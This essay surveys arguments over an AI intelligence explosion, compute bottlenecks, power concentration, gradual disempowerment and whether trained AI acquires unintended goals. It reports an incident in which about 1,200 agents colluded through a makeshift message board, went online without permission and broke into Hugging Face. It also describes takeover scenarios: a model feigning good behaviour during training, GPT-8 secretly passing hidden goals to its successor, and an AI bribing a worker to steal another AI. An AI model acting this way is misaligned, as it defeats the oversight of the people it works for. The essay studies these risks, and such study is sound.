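Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that machines would also find research increasingly difficult, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher. Even a small decline in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

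Most people who model an explosion accept this, but they expect the number of researchers to grow faster than the difficulty. Once machines can do all the research, software that needs half as much computing power lets a company run twice as many machine researchers on the same chips. Ord shows how this affects the exponent. In a standard economic model, the speed of progress is proportional to

L^λ × I^(1 − β)

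where L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the labour comes from machines, L is proportional to I, so the exponents add up to r = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they confusingly also call r. It is the return on research: the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. It generally differs from the exponent, but both pass 1 at the same point. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds an estimate to those that others had published:

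| Field | Central estimate of the return on research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, from another study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli's figure comes from comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Each year, the computing power needed for a given task fell about 2.5-fold, while research staff at leading companies grew only slightly more slowly, about 2.4-fold.

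*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent reply to the critics. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They average earlier estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the exponent is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. This assumes that machines do all the research and that nothing else slows them down.

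A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that computing power grew along with the research effort, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case the true return is lower. They also note that it could be higher, for example because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the measured returns are so close to 1 that more researchers might well make up for it.

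### Bottlenecks

Thorstad next argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the process becomes only ten times as fast.

Tadepalli answers that the slow part can keep shrinking. He estimates, from data on how long research tasks take people, that machines take over about 60% of the remaining human work each time their time horizon doubles. (A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half its attempts.) If people still do 10% of the work, two doublings reduce their share to 4% and then to 1.6%. By Thorstad's arithmetic, this raises the limit on the speed-up from 10 times to 25 and then to about 60.

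In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires machines to become more efficient as well as take over more tasks, because a fixed stock of chips spread over more tasks does less on each. His central estimates satisfy the first condition barely and the second comfortably. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both held in 49% of simulations, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also assumes that the tasks that take people longest are the hardest to automate. But choosing the right experiment might take a good scientist ten minutes and still be one of the last things machines learn to do.

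The chips needed for experiments could be a bottleneck that is harder to overcome. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well thinking can replace computing power in AI research. In their basic model, thinking replaces computing power easily, so a company with a fixed number of chips could keep accelerating its research. In another model, experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and more thinking doesn't help once all the chips are in use.

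Chan and colleagues accept that software alone can't drive an explosion if the second model is right. More efficient software wouldn't necessarily help, because companies would use it to train larger systems, which would need larger experiments. But researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and machines might learn to do this better. Companies hold most of the data that could settle the question. Until they publish it, the need for larger experiments seems a better reason to doubt an explosion than the general point that ideas get harder to find.

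Training time is another constraint, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord proves that ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero, however large the improvements are. A minimum training time therefore rules that out, but it doesn't rule out growth that most people would call an explosion. If each generation took three months and was ten times as capable as the last, machines would be 10,000 times as capable after a year.

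Physical limits also constrain growth. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't keep shrinking for much longer. Every growth process stops somewhere, but nothing suggests that the growth of machine intelligence has to stop near human ability.

### How hard each part of intelligence is to improve

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Sebastian Benthall pointed out that Bostrom hadn't considered that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to ability, they cancel out, so the exponent r is 0 and ability rises at a steady rate with no explosion.

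To find out how recalcitrant intelligence is, Benthall studied prediction, which a machine would need for everything from hacking to persuasion. He imagined a machine that starts with some beliefs about how likely various hypotheses are and revises them as data come in. Such a machine could improve its predictions in four ways:

- **More accurate calculation:** it can't do better than perfect accuracy.
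- **Faster calculation:** its hardware sets a maximum speed.
- **Better starting beliefs:** these are whatever it believed before it saw any data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them.
- **Better data:** there is no obvious limit, but it has to get the data from the outside world.

Benthall concluded that a machine couldn't undergo an intelligence explosion through self-modification alone, and that policymakers should worry more about who controls data. He admitted that his argument wasn't decisive.

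The argument from limits shows that limits exist, but not how far away they are. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance with a language model fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, and a substantial part of this came from software. Starting beliefs are also less of a constraint than they seem. A machine may be unable to correct its own starting beliefs, but it can study which designs have worked and build a successor with better ones.

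Benthall's argument about data is stronger for some subjects than for others. In mathematics and programming, models now produce their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research is partly like this, because a machine can change a program, run it and measure the result within a data centre. But Ord remarks in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, that a machine that learned to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Benthall's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that machines will quickly become superhuman at everything than to doubt that they will speed up AI research.

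### Knowledge and reasoning

Geist's historical argument begins in 1957, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were working on the General Problem Solver, a program that could in principle solve any problem fully specified in symbols. They also tried to make it improve itself. It could solve logic puzzles, but it was bad at practical problems, which rarely come fully specified. By the 1970s the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had concluded that almost any method of reasoning would do, because "the power resides in the knowledge". Geist inferred that a machine couldn't become superintelligent just by refining the way it reasons.

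His most interesting example is EURISKO, a program that could invent new concepts and new rules for inventing them. Its designer, Douglas Lenat, entered it in a national tournament of a space-war game in 1981. Experienced players laughed at its strange fleet, but it beat them all. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different strategy. But most of its ideas were stupid, and without Lenat's help it could identify them only by testing every idea exhaustively in simulated battles. Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit for the win. He eventually had to limit the program's ability to modify itself, because some of its changes damaged its control system.

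Geist adds that more knowledge can make questions slower to answer. By the end of the 1980s, mathematicians had shown that answering even a simple question from a store of knowledge can take exponential time in the worst case. But the worst case may be rare, and machines can use rough rules that usually work, as people do. Geist did not think these obstacles would prevent machines from reaching human-level intelligence.

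Language models have weakened his contrast between knowledge and reasoning, because they absorb huge amounts of knowledge from text without someone like Lenat entering it by hand. They can also test their own programs, much as EURISKO tested its fleets, but they may still need help deciding which ideas are worth testing. Ord makes a modern version of this argument in the interview. He thinks AI research depends on spotting important problems and inventing new designs, which current systems haven't shown they can do. This is one of his reasons for thinking an explosion is unlikely, though he still finds one credible enough to prepare for.

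### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics think the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a vague use of the word "intelligence". Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, separates mental ability from the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double only a couple of times. An explosion in mental ability would soon run into shortages of energy and hardware, and Vinding thinks the real question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

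Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers, who argued that small differences in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can lead to large differences in what people design. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

This is right, but, as Danaher argued, one self-amplifying ability is enough. Vinding replies with an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's chips help it design better chips, yet the company's growth has slowed. Chan and colleagues agree that such loops are common, but they think AI research could be different because machines might do nearly all of the work. Faster computers speed up only part of the work at a chip company, but if machines did nearly all AI research, each improvement to them would speed up nearly all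 of it.

Vinding's distinction matters more after an intelligence explosion than before it. Machines could become extremely good at AI research and still have to wait for factories, power stations and laboratory results before they could do much in the physical world.

### Fast progress with slow effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving fast, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and so to determine how quickly it has effects. Narayanan and Kapoor took a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

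Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases within a few years tend to forget that clinical trials take years. People who want to protect existing institutions point this out and often say no more, but Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether trials could become faster and still be safe. They also want society to prepare for many kinds of failure, and consider this resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

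Kapoor and colleagues doubt the usual forecasts of self-improvement because these rely on tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper passed review, though at a workshop, where standards can be lower. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which is sensible, since a result from mid-2026 may not hold for long.

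Slow institutions protect against some dangers better than others. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a new system, but a machine that had escaped its owners' control would act without the hospital's approval. AI companies also adopt their own inventions quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Sotos argued that treatments lag behind diseases, so institutional delays could hold back AI's benefits more than its harms.

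But a hostile machine would face some delays too. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It would lack experience, contacts and other people's trust, and he thinks it might take six months to twenty years to become good at senior work, depending on the job. The machine could shorten this by pooling the experience of many copies, but it would still have to wait for events to happen before it could learn from them.

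### The warning signs and the predictions that failed

Sceptics used to describe the evidence that would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues would have called it absurd that a superintelligence might emerge from some hacker's basement without warning. They would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of confinement and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved famous mathematical problems, all of which they expected to see long before a superintelligence.

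Both signs had appeared by September 2026. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Aaronson has lost patience with people who respond to each such event by naming another that would convince them. He now says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he was wrong.

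He has a strong case against anyone who named a test and then ignored the result. But the signs don't measure r, because AI could solve great mathematical problems while still contributing too little to AI research to sustain an acceleration. The old sceptics were also right that the signs would come first. They came publicly, from large companies, over several years.

Events have overtaken several other sceptical claims:

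- Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which machine performance grew exponentially. Time horizons are now such a measure. Tadepalli reports that they doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days if one counts only from 2023.
- Geist wrote in 2015 that neural networks had yet to show the kind of reasoning EURISKO did. Neural networks now solve research problems in mathematics. He also mocked a scenario in which a machine solves the problem of protein folding and then uses the solution to build deadly nanotechnology. AlphaFold has since done much of the first part, although it learned from decades of laboratory results, and no machine has managed the rest.
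- Vinding doubted that learning by trial and error with easy feedback could bring machines significantly closer to the full range of human abilities. It has since produced much of their progress in mathematics and programming.

Optimists have made worse mistakes. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, which was thirty years too early. The growth in time horizons also doesn't refute Thorstad's main argument, because developers used far more computing power each year to achieve it. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to better software, and an explosion driven by software would have to continue without the rest.

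### Whether indifferent goals are dangerous without an explosion

Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, the case for alarm needs much more support. If machines improve slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react, so one machine is less likely to dominate the world. If machines end up less powerful than Bostrom imagined, someone has to show that they could still destroy humanity, which even deliberately using every nuclear weapon probably wouldn't do. And if the danger is far off, today's safety research may be useless for the machines that eventually arrive.

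Suppose machines become dangerous when I in the growth equation reaches 100. This happens at time 1.8 with r = 1.5, at about 4.6 with r = 1, and at 18 with r = 0.5. The slowest path takes ten times as long as the fastest, but it still reaches the dangerous level. None of MIRI's four premises is about speed. The danger would end if ability levelled off at a harmless level, or if people used the extra time to learn how to give machines the right goals.

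The critics give little reason to expect ability to level off so early. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, and Geist thought human-level AI was possible. Even machines only as good as the best people could be formidable in large numbers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if machines of that quality needed no more computing power than today's.

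The extra time would let engineers learn from the failures of weaker machines. But even a temporary acceleration could shorten this time. Ord worries that if five years of progress happened in one, society might skip the manageable failures that usually lead to better rules.

Thorstad's point about distance in time is weaker than it was. Ord doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion and is very uncertain about dates, but his middle estimate for when AI will be capable of taking over the world is 2038. A student starting a doctorate in AI safety now would still be early in their career in 2038.

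Machines could also pass bad goals on to their successors without an intelligence explosion. Ord gives the example of a model called GPT-8 that secretly has its own goals while it helps to design GPT-9. It could give GPT-9 the same goals, and one misaligned model could then make every later one misaligned. This requires only that machines do much of the design work and that people fail to notice.

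Geist thought a machine's goals were more likely to change than to persist. A machine that keeps inventing new concepts has to translate its goals into them, and it can't guarantee that their meaning will stay the same. He expected these goals to change rapidly, probably into something like the biological urges to survive and reproduce. He meant this as an objection to Bostrom's hope of building a friendly superintelligence. But if he is right, a machine that starts with good goals could lose them through ordinary learning, even if its abilities grow slowly.

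## The view that misaligned goals are one danger among several

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion, or think one possible, deny that indifferent goals are its central danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that misaligned machines might take over, and think this risk gets too little attention. But they reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, that people will either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and have it solve all their other problems. They expect an explosion to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions, which people could get wrong even with perfectly obedient machines.

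### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who wrote the paper for the research organisation Forethought, note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI of a given quality becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on, so AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research. But if AI did as much research as people one year and 25 times as much the next, the total would grow about 13-fold. They conclude that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

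To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The compression matters because human thinking would not speed up with everything else. It would be as if people had lived through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

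MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the resulting challenges into ten groups:

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | A misaligned system behaves well during training and seizes power later |
| Destructive technologies | One deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar |
| Concentration of power | A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with machines that never disobey |
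| Lock-in of values | A regime stores its ideology in machines and copies it unchanged for centuries |
| AI agents and digital minds | If every copy of a conscious AI had a vote, those that copied themselves fastest would win elections |
| Space | The first country to exploit the solar system's resources outgrows all the others without a war |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety grow faster, and more careful ones lower their standards to keep up |
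| Public reasoning | Persuasive AI spreads falsehoods, or people become so wary that they reject good arguments too |
| Abundance | A few owners keep nearly all the new wealth |
| Unknown problems | Nobody in 1925 could have foreseen most of the next century's discoveries |

AI takeover is only one item in ten, but the length of the list doesn't show how likely or how serious each item is.

### Why an aligned superintelligence might come too late

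One reply is that people should solve alignment first and let an aligned superintelligence deal with the other dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reply in some cases. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, because it will probably come late in the intelligence explosion.

Other dangers could come before superintelligence. A general might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. A later superintelligence could in principle restore the old government, but the general would control that superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise earlier than AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

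Some solutions are also available only for a while. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and people may agree to share power only while they don't know who will have it. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and its rival has an 80% chance. A treaty would give them 20% and 80% of the world's resources, whoever wins. Suppose also that extra resources are worth less and less, so that a share s is worth √s. The weaker country then prefers the treaty, worth about 0.45 (√0.2), to a 20% chance of everything, worth 0.2. The stronger country also prefers the treaty, worth about 0.89 (√0.8), to an 80% chance of everything, worth 0.8. But after the stronger country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is still worth 0.89, so it no longer has a reason to sign.

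It would have the same reason to break a treaty it had already signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible, and hope that AI could help enforce them.

The case for treating misaligned goals as one danger among several is strongest for dangers involving power, because an obedient machine can't be relied on to correct the people it obeys. The case is weaker for problems such as misleading propaganda, which an aligned superintelligence might help people undo later.

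### Nielsen's argument about power

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger lies in the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines control that power. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and is contagious before symptoms appear. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders developed chemical and biological weapons to help bring about the apocalypse they had predicted.

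A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful for making pandemic agents. Nielsen expects safeguards to remain fragile because "understand reality" is a clear goal, while people will never agree on which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies and open-source groups would withhold different information than a company that sells chatbots would.

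Nielsen's argument depends on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some cheap and easily made technology could end humanity or kill most people. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, which some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise. Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. If one does, people might need centuries to find it, while a superintelligence might find it quickly and help almost anyone to use it. Sotos also worried about the means of destruction but concluded that superintelligence was unimportant, whereas Nielsen thinks it could put those means within almost everyone's reach.

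Nielsen complains that people who find rogue machines implausible then dismiss the whole danger. Steckler (2026) makes a similar point about policy in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He doubts that rogue AI will overthrow governments by force and expects national security officials to dismiss such stories. He thinks they would listen more readily to warnings about poorly controlled AI in the armed forces.

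Nielsen argues, more controversially, that work on alignment can make people less safe. Training ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, which is one alignment method, made it polite enough to become a hugely successful product, and that success helped start a race towards superintelligence. He compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer, who needs it but will lose races by training nothing else. He fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he doesn't recommend that anyone build unaligned machines.

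Whether he is right depends on how much sooner this work brings superintelligence and how much safer it makes the result. He estimates neither. He also goes too far in saying that it doesn't matter whether people control the machines, because few people want everyone dead, but an indifferent machine would kill anyone in its way.

He could answer, as Sotos would, that the risk grows with the number of people who have the means. Suppose each group with a superintelligence has a 0.1% chance per year of using it to destroy civilization. With ten such groups, the yearly risk is about 1%. With a thousand, it is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Restricting superintelligence to a few groups would greatly reduce this risk but would also give those groups enormous power over everyone else. Nielsen would prefer to strengthen governments, other institutions and defences outside the AI companies, though he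 doesn't claim to know how to make this work.

### A small group with obedient machines

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would remove this check. The danger could also come from a company. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies are within a few months of one another. If machines accelerate AI research, the same lead in time will mean a much larger gap in ability. A company that is three months ahead has twice the ability of its rivals if ability doubles every three months, but more than 8,000 times their ability if it doubles every week. The police and armed forces might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against that same AI.

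Cotra considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but a closer race would leave each of them less time to work on alignment. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would need to check that the companies complied.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, cautions that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power would do harm and why people couldn't correct it. The automated army is part of the explanation, because it replaces soldiers who might have refused to fire. Permanence needs further explanation, since dictators die and their successors often change course. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machines could preserve a regime's values indefinitely, though the next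 dictator might order the machines to adopt new ones.

The best available estimate, from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment. Most of this risk involves a head of government. The main routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own governments could see the threat and stop them. These figures are rough because they come from gut estimates and a simple model built on more gut estimates.

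*New 80k problem profile*, a forum post, mentions two objections to distinguishing human takeover from AI takeover. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power. This seems plausible, because anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with weapons and has probably dismissed the people who could have noticed that it had goals of its own. The second is that it hardly matters who wins, because most of the future's value would be lost either way. This is less convincing, since a ruler who cared even slightly about other people might leave them enough to live well.

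### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. If machines do the work, workers lose their wages and their power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

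Each loss could make the others harder to reverse. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough. Even if every system did what its owners wanted, competition could still lead companies to replace most people.

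Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while the human share falls from 100% to 1%. People are then ten times richer in total. But if machines' use of land and energy makes food 50 times more expensive, people can afford only a fifth as much food. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could plausibly end in extinction.

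*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ends humanity or ruins its prospects. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

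The two accounts call for different precautions. Backup systems and stronger institutions would help prevent the collapse Kasirzadeh fears. They might do little about the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because an economy can be resilient without depending on people.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts leave out resistance. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, and people slide towards disaster without seriously opposing it. He points out that people act on what they expect. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a society that expects machines to replace it might revolt, split or go to war long before the machines could do so. He suspects that the expectation of advanced AI could be more disruptive than the AI itself.

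He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Workers have the most power to resist while employers still need them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a sudden jump in AI ability, and an intelligence explosion would leave less time for resistance to work.

### Five ways AI could kill everyone

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or nearly all humans. Tsimerman is the mathematician who later gave up mathematical research for AI safety. They ask who, if anyone, intends to kill, and describe one scenario for each answer:

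| Who intends to kill | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots do nearly all the work, gain legal rights and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels earn more than crops, so they replace farms, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate when an enemy crosses a line. One violation leads to ever larger counterattacks, and leaders can't stop them without looking weak. |
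| Institutions | Robotics companies with their own forces fight their governments. One company releases a deadly pathogen and tries to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the negotiations fail. |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse the murder of humanity in a simulated world until they have solved every problem with their plan, then carry it out. |
| AI | A social media system bribes and frightens a worker into stealing a more general AI. The two systems take power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and harvest the survivors as material. |

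If a case fits more than one class, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the earliest one. They also count a killing as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people but the violence spread to nearly everyone. This is why the drone war counts as intentional killing by states, even though no government in the story wants to end humanity.

Critch and Tsimerman present the scenarios as possibilities and don't say how likely each is. The scenarios show that a world with no misaligned machines could still destroy itself. But indifference could be involved in more than one of the five classes, since an indifferent machine could kill people either deliberately or, as with the solar panels, as a side effect.

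### What the two sides disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. The September 2026 revision of the paper, first released in December 2025, uses transcripts of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme. Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments about AI into premises and conclusions, and a third combined the results. Two people checked 200 of these arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

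This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic argument with each optimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%), the two conclusions were incompatible. They then looked for the roots of each disagreement, meaning the differences that would remain even if the two speakers settled the others. In an average pair, 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values.

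The most common pessimistic argument, made 14 times by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. In another 11 arguments, speakers said that technology is outpacing human oversight. On the other side, ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and in six arguments, speakers said that designed machines would lack the drives that evolution gave living things.

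Indifferent goals were therefore the leading fear among these pessimists, but far from the only one. The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, and a popular argument isn't necessarily correct. The study also compares pessimists with optimists, so it can't show how people who fear a dictator differ from people who fear an indifferent machine. That disagreement could well depend more on values, because it involves comparing tyranny with extinction.

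### Whether alignment comes first

People who consider indifferent goals the central danger have a strong reply to this view, which is that people who have lost control can't solve any of the other problems. Rules about digital minds or the ownership of asteroids have no effect if a machine ignores them. MIRI would add that even a dictator needs a superintelligence that obeys.

But people can lose control to a ruler as well as to a machine. If a dictator with a loyal automated army takes power first, everyone else loses the chance to solve the remaining problems, and alignment would make that army more reliable. The reply therefore shows that alignment is necessary before anyone builds a superintelligence, but not that other safeguards can wait until afterwards. If "central" means that people must solve alignment before the other problems, the claim is only partly right, because limits on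 who may command the machines are needed just as early.

If "central" means most likely, whether misaligned goals are the central danger depends on the chance of solving alignment. Suppose superintelligence arrives this century and every failure of alignment ends in disaster. With a 50% chance of solving alignment, the risk from misaligned machines is 50%, and the risk of rule by a tiny group is 11.5% (0.5 × nonplus's estimate of 23%). With a 90% chance, the risks are 10% and about 21%, and they are equal when the chance is about 81%. Some failures of alignment might be harmless, and a tiny group might rule well, so these figures compare losses of control rather than catastrophes. Still, someone optimistic about alignment has good reason to worry more about people than machines, though machines are the greater danger if MIRI's much bleaker view of alignment is right.

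The case for calling indifferent superintelligence the central danger is stronger if "central" means worst, because most of the other dangers would probably leave survivors, and some would leave people rich. But a cruel and permanent dictatorship could be worse than extinction, and gradual loss of influence might also end in extinction.

Cotra's proposal to train models to obey the law shows how closely the problems are connected. Companies would have to know how to give a machine the goal of obeying the law, and everyone else would need a way to stop whoever controlled the machines from rewriting it.

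## Do capable AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended?

MIRI's case for alarm depends on the claim that training gives very capable AI systems goals their developers didn't intend. Some critics deny that AI systems have goals, or have any that could endanger people. Others accept that they have goals but think training mostly produces the ones developers want. Whether AI systems have goals depends partly on how "goal" is defined, but researchers can now test what training produces.

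### Whether AI wants anything

In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it had any. He now considers what he said that day to be among the arguments people think of when they first consider the subject, which already have well-known replies.

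The usual reply is that a machine can be dangerous without wanting anything in the human sense. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), Computational Complexity's sceptical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the two accept that AI has no wants of its own but hold that people can reason about it as though it did. For example, a chess player who assumes that Stockfish is trying to win will predict its moves better than one who assumes nothing, whatever goes on inside the program.

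But this way of reasoning is useful only where its predictions are correct. A thermostat behaves as though it wanted the room at 20 degrees, yet nobody expects it to stop people from opening a window. An AI system might likewise look purposeful in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones. The danger depends on how consistently a machine pushes towards an outcome when circumstances change.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry's answer in *What Does AI Want?* is "nothing much". He and Simon Friederich have compared the development of AI to the domestication of animals, since people decide which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. This is a serious objection to MIRI's comparison with natural selection. Its weakness is that developers don't inspect each change that training makes, so training can also favour a trait that scores well only because it makes a system look docile.

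### Pseudo-agents

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) explains how a system could push towards an outcome without being dangerous. The classic argument for danger concerns a machine that always picks the option that scores best on one fixed measure. Such a machine has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which is the basis of instrumental convergence. Grace calls a machine that pushes towards an outcome without maximising anything a "pseudo-agent".

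Every real machine is a pseudo-agent to some extent, because perfect maximisation would take more computing power than any machine has. Grace imagines a range of thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a better one also controls the windows. The most extreme one pays for research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

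She thinks many useful machines could stay near the harmless end. For example, a household robot might run on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough good rules, it would tidy the house reliably. But it wouldn't look for new ways to tidy it, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself.

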